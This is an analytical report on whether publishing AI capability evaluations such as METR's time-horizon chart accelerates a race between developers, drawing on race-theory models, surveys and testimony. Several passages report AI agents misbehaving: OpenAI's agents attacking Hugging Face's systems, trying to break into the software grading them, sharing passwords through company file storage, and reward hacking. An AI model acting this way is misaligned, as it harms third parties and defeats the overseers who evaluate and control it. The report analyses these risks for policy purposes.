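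Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than expected from extrapolating METR's chart, and this would matter more than his other finding if it held up. A constant gap would only delay the point at which agents can do ordinary research, but a widening gap would mean that METR's doubling time doesn't apply to ordinary research. Four months of data from one company is too little to tell which is happening.

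### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The models had to find background information themselves and use ordinary tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standard it applies to employees. AI had failed every task in an earlier attempt by one of Epoch's researchers. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

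*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) extended the test to newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A buyer who relied on the index would have missed this difference. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre.

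An average score of 82% makes a model's work seem closer to an employee's than it is. If a report has to meet ten requirements and the model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, only about 14% of its reports will meet all ten. Someone has to find the faults in the rest. Real faults tend to cluster in the same reports, so the true share would probably be higher, but the average is still a poor guide to how many reports an employer could use without changes.

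How the models failed matters as much as their scores. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for any company that hopes to replace human reviewers with AI ones.

Epoch is one small organisation, and its staff wrote the tasks, set the standard and graded the work. They have no AI model to sell, but people may be strict when they judge an AI's attempt at their own job. Epoch's work also differs from training models, where more of the tasks have a measurable score to improve. The test is better evidence about research judgement than about engineering, and its results are consistent with METR's finding that models are much weaker at research judgement.

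### One system, four success rates

METR's data on Opus 4.6 show how far a best-of-many score can differ from everyday performance. Of 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. A company could report either 74% or 21% as the share of these tasks the model can do.

What a user would experience depends on who picks the answer. Imagine a system that has a 20% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and let it make ten independent attempts. The chance that at least one is right is

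1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The user benefits from that 89% only by recognising the right attempt. The table compares ways of choosing one. The two rows with an auditor use the rates at which Luo and colleagues' language model caught faults and raised false alarms, on the assumption that the user picks at random among the attempts that pass.

| How the user picks an answer | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Take the first attempt | 20% |
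| Make ten attempts; an auditor reads only the papers | 21% |
| Make ten attempts; an auditor also reads the code and logs | 44% |
| Make ten attempts; an automatic test always finds a correct one | 89% |

The model is equally capable in all four rows. The 89% is realistic for a proof that a computer can check or a program with very thorough tests. In research where nobody can easily tell a good result from a bad one, ten attempts cost ten times as much as one and add almost nothing. A company that advertises the 89% to a customer with that kind of work is presenting an upper bound as typical performance.

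Later models may soon reach 89% on the first attempt, so dismissing that score as a trick is the opposite mistake. METR's curve gives a rough idea of when. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, raising the success rate on a fixed set of tasks from 20% to 89% requires a horizon about 59 times as long, or almost six doublings. That would take about 21 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or nearly three and a half years at the older rate of seven months.

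Recent results support taking high scores seriously. Epoch's best result rose from 65% to 82% between its October and November reports, although the two rounds may not be strictly comparable. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarised METR's study of Anthropic as finding no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. He wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. Improvements on tasks with automatic tests may also carry over slowly to work that depends on judgement, in which case 21 months would be far too short for that work.

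The right number to use depends on how soon the decision takes effect. A manager handing work to an agent this week should use the first-attempt rate, adjusted for how well her staff can check the results. A safety team that needs a year or more to build stronger security should plan for the 89% reached with extra attempts, since a new model may come close to that rate on its first attempt by the time the work is finished.

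## Theory: when publishing capability information speeds a race

A safety team that plans for the best score a model might reach also has to decide who else should see that score. Someone who makes a decision alone never loses by learning more, because they can ignore what they learn. In a race, rivals react to what they learn, and their reaction can leave everyone worse off. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) traces the idea that information can have negative value to Thomas Schelling's work in 1960. Researchers have since modelled when this idea applies to races for dangerous technologies. These theoretical models can show what would have to be true for publication to do harm, but not what METR's chart has done to the AI industry.

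### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

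A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Ability matters less when µ is small, so a weak team can then easily win by cutting corners.

The two-team race is easiest to solve when both teams know each other's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead by ∆. To overtake it, the follower has to choose a safety level at least ∆ below the leader's, so winning would be worth about s − ∆ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The follower therefore holds back only if

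(1 − e) × s ≥ s − ∆, which means s ≤ ∆ / e

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the follower to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If its lead is only 0.1, the chance is 90%.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners and strong ones can afford to be careful. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of c / (1 + e), or 1 if that is lower. If teams don't even know their own capability, both choose µ / (2e), with the same limit. In all three cases, neither team could do better by changing its choice alone. Averaging over the possible capabilities, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

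| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, and people often cite the model for this result. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could reasonably argue that AI researchers were ignorant of their own capability, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Today's developers constantly test their own models, so the result matters little for AI evaluations now. Publishing a score can only move developers from the "each knows its own" column towards the last one.

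That move raises the risk in the second row and lowers it in the third. When teams know only their own capability, a disaster is likely only if all of them are weak. When they know everyone's, it is likely whenever the top two are close, even if both are strong. The more ability matters, the rarer it is for every team to be weak enough to take risks, so publication becomes relatively riskier. At an enmity of 0.5, it is the riskier condition once µ passes about 1.7.

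The last row has the same enmity and µ as the second, but five teams instead of two. The risk is much higher and barely depends on what the teams know. Several companies are building frontier AI, so the number of competitors may matter more than what they publish.

### What luck changes

Armstrong and colleagues assume that even the smallest advantage wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, kept the rest of the model but let luck affect the result:

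P(first team wins) = exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

Here k is a team's capability minus its safety level, and m measures how decisive the race is. With an advantage of 0.2 in k, a team wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and almost always if m is 50.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that publishing capabilities is riskier than keeping them private only when decisiveness is high. In the example they plotted, the switch came when decisiveness (m) reached 6. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot, so cutting corners adds little to a team's chance of winning, even if it knows its rival is close. Publication also shows some teams that they are far behind, which gives them less reason to cut corners. People who believe that a small lead in AI decides everything therefore have the most reason to fear publication, although in politics they usually conclude that their own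 side should hurry.

The paper's historical cases show both effects. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Soviet leaders encouraged that belief. The United States rushed to build missiles, and by the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public figures might have prevented some of that build-up. The public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik, however, sped up American work. President Eisenhower gave new priority to a repeatedly delayed satellite project, and the first American satellite launched within four months of Sputnik.

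Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so they don't test it. Neither case closely resembles a benchmark score. Sputnik, for example, was a spectacular demonstration that anyone with a radio could confirm.

One extension of the model, in which the loser's precautions also matter, fits AI better than the basic model, in which only the winner can cause a disaster. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face's systems though OpenAI had not won any race. In the extension, each team benefits less from its own precautions because a careless rival can undo them. If both teams' precautions count equally, enmity is 1 and neither team knows either team's capability, the teams choose half as much safety as in the basic model, unless they would have had safety to spare there.

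### Trust, and news that a rival has stopped

In both models, the race is a single choice of how careful to be. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead studies two firms that race over time and can stop for good. Advancing the technology risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built. When the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does.

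Two things get in the way. A firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, and it suspects that the rival may be a "crazy type" that never will. In the paper's numerical example, if one unit of time is a year, racing carries about a 63% chance of disaster within the first year. Suppose each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. What happens then depends on how quickly news travels:

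- If the average delay is longer than about 2.3 years, waiting for proof is too dangerous, so rational firms can stop together at the start. They may also both race forever.
- If the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm prefers to wait until it sees the other stop. Since both wait, neither stops.
- If the delay is shorter than about seven months, a firm can afford to stop first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

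A small increase in transparency can therefore make things worse, even if a large one would make them better. Trust that a rival is rational helps more reliably. If the odds that a rival is rational are twice the odds a firm needs before it will stop first, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most a quarter.

This result does not apply directly to published scores, because the firms in the model are waiting for news that a rival has stopped. A RE-Bench score measures what a finished model can do and doesn't show whether its developer is training the next one. Evaluators working inside a company could report whether it has stopped. Clark drew a similar lesson from the paper, arguing that a slowdown would need both regular information-sharing and tools to verify what companies share.

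Published scores could still affect the firms' incentives. If the firms trust each other completely, the minimum speed at which news must travel to rule out racing forever is

minimum speed of news = r × α / (λ − α + β)

r is how heavily firms discount the future, α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own progress, β is how fast its profit shrinks with the rival's progress, and λ is the danger. In the example, r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1, so the firms can tolerate an average delay of up to 15 years. If a high score convinces them that progress is more profitable, and α rises to 0.6, the limit falls to about 11 years. If it convinces them that the technology is more dangerous, and λ rises to 1.2, the limit rises to 19 years. One score could easily do both, and its effect on the race would then depend on which the firms take more seriously.

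Fudenberg and Koh also warn that their conclusions change if the danger persists after firms stop racing. Firms that already face a severe risk have less future profit to protect, so a higher level of danger can make them race for longer.

Their next paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can choose their speed and resume after a pause. The risk grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety research, which advances steadily. If firms can see each other's progress, they may both keep to a safe pace, because each knows the other would respond if it sped up.

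This restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its best models until release. Suppose safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and both firms keep pace with it. A firm that secretly goes at full speed for six months will gain a lead of three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. The paper therefore favours openness about internal models, which developers most want to keep secret. It gives little reason to publish more scores for models already on sale.

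### A warning that rivals also hear

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a situation much closer to a dangerous capability evaluation. A laboratory finds solid evidence of a dangerous capability and can warn the public. If it does, defenders take precautions, which lowers the risk of an accident. But a rival may infer that the laboratory has made progress and speed up its own research, which raises the risk.

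A laboratory with a valuable lead has the most to lose if its rival speeds up, so advanced laboratories stay quiet more often. The rival knows this and infers less progress from a voluntary warning than from a compulsory one. Because the laboratory would also suffer in an accident, whether it warns carries information about safety. If its only gain from warning is a lower risk of accidents, it will warn only when it expects the benefit of the precautions to outweigh the harm from the rival's response.

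Publicity undermines this reassurance. A company that also gains customers, investors or prestige from a warning may issue one even when the rival's response does more harm than the precautions do good. In Ding's numerical example, a reward for warning can be helpful at first, because it brings out warnings that laboratories would have withheld, but a large reward is harmful:

| Outside reward for warning | Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
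|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.7 | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.3 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.3 | 100% | +0.077 |
| 3.3, with a confidential channel as well | 8% | −0.159 |

In the last row, the laboratory can also report confidentially to a smaller group of defenders. Some advanced laboratories choose to do so, and the reduction in risk becomes more than six times as large. Ding picked the numbers, so they aren't estimates, but the pattern is a good reason to give companies somewhere to report besides the press.

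In the model, a warning certifies a danger without revealing how capable the AI system is. Real warnings can reveal both, which probably makes them riskier. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, for example, included a summary of its performance. Ding notes that public records can't establish whether that announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. There is clearer evidence that OpenAI responds to other news. The company reported that it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Because rumours were enough to prompt that effort, an evaluator may not prevent similar responses by keeping its results confidential.

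### What a score tells a rival

Published time horizons are too imprecise for companies to know exactly how capable each of them is. At the current doubling time, METR's error bars cover about 3.6 months of progress in each direction. If two companies are three months apart, their published horizons may not show which one is ahead, so neither can adjust its precautions to the size of the gap the way the leader does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

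Rivals also learn little from a score if they can already use the model. Most evaluations appear at or after a model's release, when competitors can run their own tests. Rivals learn more from results for unreleased models. When Kaplan published loss curves for three such models, OpenAI learned something it couldn't have found out through a subscription.

Publishing methods calls for more caution than publishing scores. The race models concern what companies know about each other's position, but a published scaffold that makes agents work better could directly help every company that copies it. How much harm this does depends on whether someone else would soon have built the same thing.

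Most of these models also include only the competitors, though Ding adds defenders. In practice, scores also reach investors, who may give every competitor more money, and regulators, who may slow them all down. A model that omits these groups can show that publication might speed up a race between two companies, but not whether publication makes the world safer.

### Christiano's case for sharing

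Paul Christiano, who founded the non-profit where METR began as an evaluation team, tried to weigh the wider effects in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He wanted the team to publish more about its tasks, its results and the strengths and weaknesses of agents, even if this drew more investment into AI. His argument has four main premises:

1. Better understanding of what AI can do greatly reduces the risk.
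2. Publishing capability information improves understanding much more than it speeds up progress.
3. Faster progress now partly means slower progress later, when time is more valuable.
4. Agents built from language models are a comparatively safe kind of AI, so speeding them up does less harm.

He estimated that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times as large as the harms of acceleration, but called this a wild guess. He also thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

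In support of the first premise, Christiano argued that developers who underestimate their models will take too few precautions. Even a careful developer may wrongly assume that its model can't recognise a test or get around human control. He also expected dangerous capabilities to drive policy, unless a major incident did so first. OpenAI's August pause partly supports his view, because a possible Critical rating for cyberattacks contributed to it.

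The second premise depends on who learns from a published result. Christiano thought that people who work with language models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so publication mainly informs outsiders. Those pushing hardest for progress were already short of computing power and trained staff, so a little more enthusiasm would not speed them up much.

One difficulty is that investors are outsiders too. Sequoia based its forecast on METR's trend, the kind of effect that worried Christiano's opponents. Christiano had allowed for this, as he expected most of the acceleration to come through investment. The start-ups that raised money for automated research in 2026 relied much more on famous founders than on test scores, which fits his view that published information has a modest effect on speed.

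Christiano's third premise is the most unusual. He thought that early investment uses up the easy improvements, which leaves fewer for later. His guess was that speeding up progress by one day now, through better agents, would give back half a day later. He valued a later day at about twice as much, because researchers would have more powerful systems to study and governments would take the danger more seriously. The net effect is then

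(days regained × value of a later day) − days lost = (0.5 × 2) − 1 = 0

He was open to estimates of 0 to 0.9 days regained, which would put the net effect between a loss of one day and a gain of 0.8.

This premise looks weaker now than it did in 2023. METR's doubling time has since roughly halved, so there is little sign that early progress has used up the easy improvements. Christiano could still be right, because progress might have been even faster without the earlier investment. But AI now does a growing share of AI research, so reaching a capability a day early may also bring forward the next one. If each day lost now leads to the loss of another 0.2 days later, the net loss is 1.4 days.

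The fourth premise has proved least accurate. Christiano expected agents to work in steps that people could understand, and thought they might become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared. Critics replied that developers would train agents end to end with reinforcement learning, which would make them hard to inspect. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning. According to Clark, the OpenAI agents that tried to break into the software grading them also used the company's file storage to share passwords and techniques with each other.

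Christiano's argument doesn't depend on the last two premises, though. If the first two hold, publication can be worthwhile even when acceleration is purely harmful. Even the critic who objected most strongly to his view of agents thought that sharing capability information was good overall. Christiano also reasonably argued that secrecy isn't a safe default, since keeping the public ignorant of what AI can do could be catastrophic.

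### An evaluator's decision

Because "5 to 10 times" is a guess about publication in general, it gives an evaluator little help with a particular test. An evaluator first has to decide how hard to look for the capability. Leaving promotion aside, the expected cost of a test is

(chance the capability is present × chance of missing it × cost of a miss) + (chance it is absent × chance of a false alarm × cost of a false alarm)

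Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, give a way to estimate the chance of a miss. They treat the highest level of danger that a set of tests detects as a lower bound on the true level. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, then

P(miss) = exp(−sensitivity × distance past the threshold)

Tripling the sensitivity cubes the chance of a miss, so a 60% chance falls to about 22%. The evaluator can raise sensitivity with better tools, more attempts or a larger budget. In this model, tests never produce false alarms, so the evaluator has to add those separately.

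These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has the capability, and we count a miss as a loss of 1,000 points and a false alarm as a loss of 20. An ordinary test misses the capability in 60% of the models that have it and raises a false alarm for 5% of safe models. A generous test misses it in only 22% but raises a false alarm for 30% of safe models.

- Ordinary test: (0.1 × 0.6 × 1,000) + (0.9 × 0.05 × 20) = 60.9
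- Generous test: (0.1 × 0.22 × 1,000) + (0.9 × 0.30 × 20) = 27.4

The generous test is clearly better, even though it raises six times as many false alarms. With these costs, it stays better as long as the capability has more than about a 1.3% chance of being present.

Now suppose the evaluator publishes every score, and each high score draws enough money and effort into the race to do 200 points of harm. The ordinary test produces a high score 8.5% of the time and the generous one about 35% of the time. Publishing therefore adds 17 points of expected harm to the ordinary test and about 70 to the generous one, which brings their totals to 78 and 97. The ordinary test now looks better.

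The promotional harm comes from publishing the score, so it would be a serious mistake for an evaluator to respond by testing less thoroughly. The evaluator can avoid the harm by testing thoroughly and showing the result to fewer people. The cost then returns to 27.4, provided that the people who see the result act on it.

### When secrecy costs more than promotion

That proviso matters because a company may ignore a private warning. Suppose it ignores half of the correct warnings that only it can see, 20% of those that a regulator also sees, and 10% of those that the public sees. An ignored warning costs as much as a miss. The expected costs, rounded to the nearest point, are:

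| Who sees the score | Ordinary test | Generous test |
|---|---|---|
| The public, if promotion costs 200 per high score | 82 | 105 |
| The public, if promotion costs 50 per high score | 69 | 53 |
| The company only | 81 | 66 |
| The company and a regulator | 69 | 43 |

For the generous test, publishing is better than telling only the company if promotion does less than about 90 points of harm per high score, and better than telling a regulator if it does less than about 22. Only the harm that the score adds should count. If rivals already use the model and investors have already seen what it can do, the score may add very little harm, even if many people share the chart.

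Secrecy also does harm when other companies are about to reach the same capability without realising that they need safeguards. It can provoke a race too, if rivals think a silent competitor is further ahead than it is, as the US Air Force did with Soviet missiles. And if independent evaluators stop publishing, the only public figures will come from companies with something to sell. METR's results annoy sceptics of the industry, but Anthropic's claims about its own research would be much harder to check without those results.

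For many results, an evaluator can compromise by giving the full score, transcripts and methods only to the company and a regulator. The evaluator can then tell the public whether the model may have passed a threshold, how confident it is in that finding and what safeguards should follow. This withholds the details that would most help a competitor. It also gives advertisers less material, though saying a model "may be too dangerous to release" can be good publicity even without a score.

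Evaluators should settle such rules before they see a result. If METR published reassuring scores and withheld alarming ones, readers would soon infer that silence meant an alarming score. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* describes a similar problem, in which an informed adviser can leave the side it is trying to help worse off. Once the adviser knows the facts, it can't credibly stay silent, because it will always want to reveal the helpful ones. It can solve the problem only by committing in advance.

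## Surveys and testimony: do evaluations speed developers up?

Christiano's estimate that sharing capability information does far more good than harm was a guess, and nobody has since measured the harm directly. The best substitute is testimony from people who fund evaluations, write the tasks or work at the companies that evaluators test, though nearly all of them have a stake in the answer.

### Open Philanthropy's survey

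In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, a senior programme officer at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, planned to pay researchers to measure what agents built on language models could do in the real world. She expected this to bring superhuman AI closer, but also to convince people that such AI might arrive soon, if that was true, and to make it possible to tie precautions to measured abilities. On balance, she thought the work was worth funding.

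Cotra worried about the "unilateralist's curse". If any one of 20 funders can launch a risky project alone, the project goes ahead if the most optimistic one likes it, even if the other 19 think it harmful. She therefore surveyed 47 fairly senior people that September who had worked full-time for years on reducing existential risk from AI. She asked whether the programme would be positive or negative overall, leaving aside whether the money could do more good elsewhere.

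Of the 30 people who replied, 25 answered "positive" or "lean positive", four had no idea, one leaned negative and nobody chose "negative". Their first instincts were more mixed, as 16 liked the idea and 11 felt torn.

Even if all 17 people who did not answer were opposed, 25 of the 47 people asked, or 53%, would still have been in favour. Cotra's choice of whom to ask could have affected the result much more. She tried to cover academics, company staff, policy specialists and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about AI, but she drew up the list herself, and everyone on it already worked on AI risk.

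One critic objected that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, her email opened by saying what she wanted to launch, and the replies were not anonymous, so anybody hoping for a grant had a reason to be encouraging. Cotra did disclose that ARC Evals, the team that became METR, could not apply because she was married to Christiano. She now works at METR, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence.

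The written answers are more informative than the totals. Nate Soares, who chose "no idea", thought there was a good chance that evaluations would create a false sense of security, and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do once dangerous capabilities appeared. Oliver Habryka leaned positive, but only if the money did not go into building more capable agents. He thought a $5 million training run on game environments would be bad and runs under $1 million were probably fine. Another respondent was even more confident about dangerous capability evaluations than about Cotra's broader programme, because the evaluations focus more on safety and do less to advance AI in general.

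Respondents to the survey could answer "positive" and still believe that evaluations speed developers up, because Cotra had told them she expected some acceleration. The survey therefore doesn't show that evaluations leave developers' speed unchanged. Most respondents apparently thought the benefits outweighed the acceleration, but they answered in 2023, before METR's chart became famous and reached investors.

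Nobody seems to have repeated the survey. In a later forum discussion, one commenter thought evaluations probably did more harm than good, because they give companies a target to compete over, better tools for measuring their progress and an argument to use with investors. Another doubted that people with real power pay attention to benchmarks. A few self-selected commenters can't show that opinion in the field has changed, but a new survey would be cheap. It should ask about speed and net benefit separately, and ask people who train models the question about speed.

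### Thomas Kwa's defence

METR's Thomas Kwa, speaking only for himself, responded in a forum thread to the charge that evaluations speed developers up. A reader wrote that time horizons were very helpful for forecasting but were close to the last thing he wanted companies to optimise. Kwa conceded that it is hard to draw attention to such a measure during a boom without creating some hype. But he argued that companies already believe in recursive self-improvement and openly aim for it, while the public does not know that it could be feasible within a few years. He therefore thought the time-horizon chart mostly informs people who can reduce the danger, for example by talking to policymakers or helping companies write safety policies.

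His premise about the companies is well supported. OpenAI has announced a target date for an automated researcher, and Mirendil's founders were working on research automation at Anthropic before they started their own company. None of them is likely to have got the idea from METR. Still, a company that already wants to automate research may do so sooner if a chart helps it raise money.

Kwa named three signs to expect if the chart mainly drove investment in self-improving AI. By December 2026, the public record contained only loose matches for them.

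| Kwa's sign | Closest match in public |
|---|---|
| Companies ask METR how to make their models better agents | Developers give METR computing credits in exchange for help with testing |
| Businesses choose suppliers by time horizon | Intology cited lower cost and error at its customer Bubble, not a horizon |
| Company plans set targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter | OpenAI set dates for a research "intern" and a "researcher", with no horizon attached |

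OpenAI's plan comes closest, since it sets dates for the ability METR worries about. But the company described its targets as job titles, which suggests it would have had the same plan without METR's chart. To explain why a numerical target would matter, Kwa pointed to Moore's law, which he thinks probably sped up the chip industry by letting companies plan for the next generation of chips. A chip-maker can tell the firms that supply its machines how small the components must be in two years. An AI company cannot use a 16-hour target to instruct its suppliers in this way, because the target does not specify the data, chips or training methods needed to reach it.

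The absence of the other two signs is weak evidence against a large effect on investment. Few business contracts are public, and a company that asked METR for help would have no reason to announce it. Suppose a large effect and a small one are equally likely at the outset. If a large effect would produce a visible sign 30% of the time and a small one 5% of the time, finding no sign lowers the probability of a large effect only from 50% to about 42%.

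Kwa also tests whether investment is the chart's main effect. A chart that brought automated research forward by two months might leave none of the signs he looks for, and two months could matter a great deal. The most awkward evidence for him, which was not on his list, is the New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic had fought to outdo each other's scores. The report shows that companies can compete over the chart, though not that either company trained its models differently.

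One of his supporting arguments was that agents had shown slightly less misbehaviour, especially power-seeking, than he had expected, so METR was unlikely to push them past a danger threshold in the near term. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 weakened that argument.

In another reply in the thread, someone writing as an employee of a frontier developer said that outsiders exaggerate how much the companies care about benchmarks, because ordinary users choosing between two AI products neither know nor care about the scores. The person said that their company did care about long tasks, especially AI research tasks, and had said so openly, but that METR's benchmark had nothing to do with that interest.

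This is the most direct testimony available, and an employee is better placed than METR to know why a company trains its models as it does. But it comes from only one person, and companies would rather say they serve customers than that they pursue high scores. The argument about ordinary users also leaves out investors, who do follow METR's chart. An engineer may be right that nobody on the training team mentions the chart, but not know what the finance team shows investors.

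Outsiders would have trouble detecting training aimed at METR's chart. *How to game the METR plot* shows that a model's overall accuracy and the lengths of the tasks are enough to reproduce METR's trend, without knowing which tasks the model solved. Success on any task, long or short, therefore improves a model's place on the chart. METR has published the topics of its tasks, so a developer could practise on similar ones, but the post acknowledges that developers probably have other reasons to do so. A company would train on much the same material to sell a coding agent as to improve its place on the chart.

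### The case that measuring does harm

The opposing testimony comes from someone who contributed a task to METR's suite and is now "less proud" of having done evaluation work. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (June 2026) examines whose decisions the time-horizon chart informs. Safety researchers use the chart to plan their work, but the essay's most influential examples of other uses are the New York Times profile, an Atlantic article that treated the chart as evidence against an AI bubble, and Sequoia's essay telling founders to bet on the curve. The writer thinks the chart probably increased venture funding, reasoning that venture capitalists follow one another.

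The essay then treats AI risk as a conflict of interest between the industry and everyone else. Companies, investors and suppliers gain from automating work, while the public bears much of the risk and loses jobs. On this view, information that helps the industry more than the public is harmful, even if it is accurate. The writer believes the chart helps the industry more because people who use AI every day already have a good sense of what it can do.

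That last step is the weakest. Investors also use AI every day, and they can ask companies for private figures. If daily use makes the chart redundant for the public, the chart should be even more redundant for investors. If investors do learn something from the trend, the public can too.

The essay also concedes that most people's impressions are about six months old. At a doubling every 3.6 months, someone six months behind underestimates the time horizon by a factor of about 3.2. Specialists fall behind too. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by February METR had already measured roughly 12 hours. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecast was much too low and that a 10% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of the year again seemed about right. Without a public measurement, she would probably have taken longer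 to notice her error.

The chart has also reached people outside the industry. It was the main input to the timeline in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI development. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* says that millions of people, including the Vice President of the United States, have read, watched or heard this forecast. It also complains that such forecasts have spread confidence faster than knowledge, so this large audience isn't necessarily well informed. But it is hard to argue that the information mainly reaches investors.

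The essay's more original argument is that METR's chart, like Moore's law, both predicts progress and causes it. In 2000 Gordon Moore called his law a "self-fulfilling prophecy", because chip companies that feared falling behind invested enough to keep up with it. Carver Mead, who named the law, said in 1992 that it was really about human activity and "what you're allowed to believe". On this view, the chart can speed developers up as long as they believe their rivals will move at its pace, even if they don't train on METR's tasks or aim for a high score.

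A commenter replied that METR published the chart in March 2025, so it can't have influenced any of the models released before then. This is a strong objection to the comparison, because the horizon had already grown exponentially for six years by then, so other forces were enough to produce the trend. The commenter went too far in comparing the trend to a law of physics, though, since the computing behind it depends on how much people decide to spend.

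Progress since March 2025 doesn't show whether METR's chart affected the pace. If companies had treated METR's line as the expected pace, progress might have stayed close to it, but the doubling time roughly halved. The writer could answer that Moore described companies investing to move "at least as fast" as the curve. Too much else changed in the same period, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more help from AI in research, to isolate the chart's effect.

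*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* praises most of METR's work and calls for more evaluations that imply how developers should behave. For example, a test of whether people can monitor a model's reasoning gives companies a reason to make their models easier to monitor. Companies competing for high scores on such a test would be competing to be safer, so even the promotional effect would be useful. But these tests could not replace measurements of research ability, because people also need to know how urgently they need monitoring that works.

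### Help through methods and people

A chart can only encourage developers, but an evaluator's methods and staff can help them directly. One critic of METR argued that an evaluator who elicits a model's abilities badly gives false reassurance with the low scores, while one who does it well is doing free public research on how to make agents better.

METR's experience suggests that the second problem is small, at least for software tasks, since developers have far larger teams and evidently did not need METR's software. According to a reply to this critic, METR put a lot of effort into its scaffolds and beat many commercial ones on its own benchmark, but the gains were small compared with those developers got from another six months of training. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* noted that METR later tried the companies' own scaffolds, Codex and Claude Code,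 and found no significant difference from its own.

Staff may matter more. In 2025 three people left the research group Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. In *Chris_Leong's Shortform*, Leong argued that such departures significantly weaken the case that funding the organisation they left does good, and that safety groups should be more careful about hiring. An Epoch employee replied that people will naturally use what they have learned for whatever they think best, and that relying only on committed safety advocates for forecasts would create an intellectual bubble.

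People who spend years studying what drives AI progress learn things that help speed it up. But screening staff for their opinions would make an evaluator's results less credible to everyone who doesn't share them, and forecasts from a group of known pessimists would be much easier to ignore. The founders might also have started a similar company without working at Epoch.

### Tests without consequences

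An evaluation can only do more good than harm if somebody acts on it. A high score impresses investors even if it changes nobody's precautions, so critics who say that companies are free to ignore evaluations are also giving a reason to worry that evaluations speed up AI development.

An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has made this criticism at length. He argued that evaluations make sense only if the law stops companies from releasing dangerous models, and that no law does. He also wrote that evaluators reverse the burden of proof by letting companies continue until someone else demonstrates a danger, when companies should have to show that their research won't kill everyone. As far as he knew, no outside evaluation had blocked, delayed or restricted a model.

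Commenters replied that he had overlooked several laws, including the European Union's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI. One compared evaluators' work to the early regulation of medicines. In 1962 the United States began to require drug companies to prove that their products were effective as well as safe. Public anger over a drug disaster made this possible, but earlier rules had already made the change easier. Lawmakers would likewise find it easier to act quickly after an AI disaster if reliable tests already existed.

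OpenAI's August 2026 pause is only a partial answer to the critic, because the company paused voluntarily. There is still no public case of a model being halted because of an outside evaluator's score for AI research.

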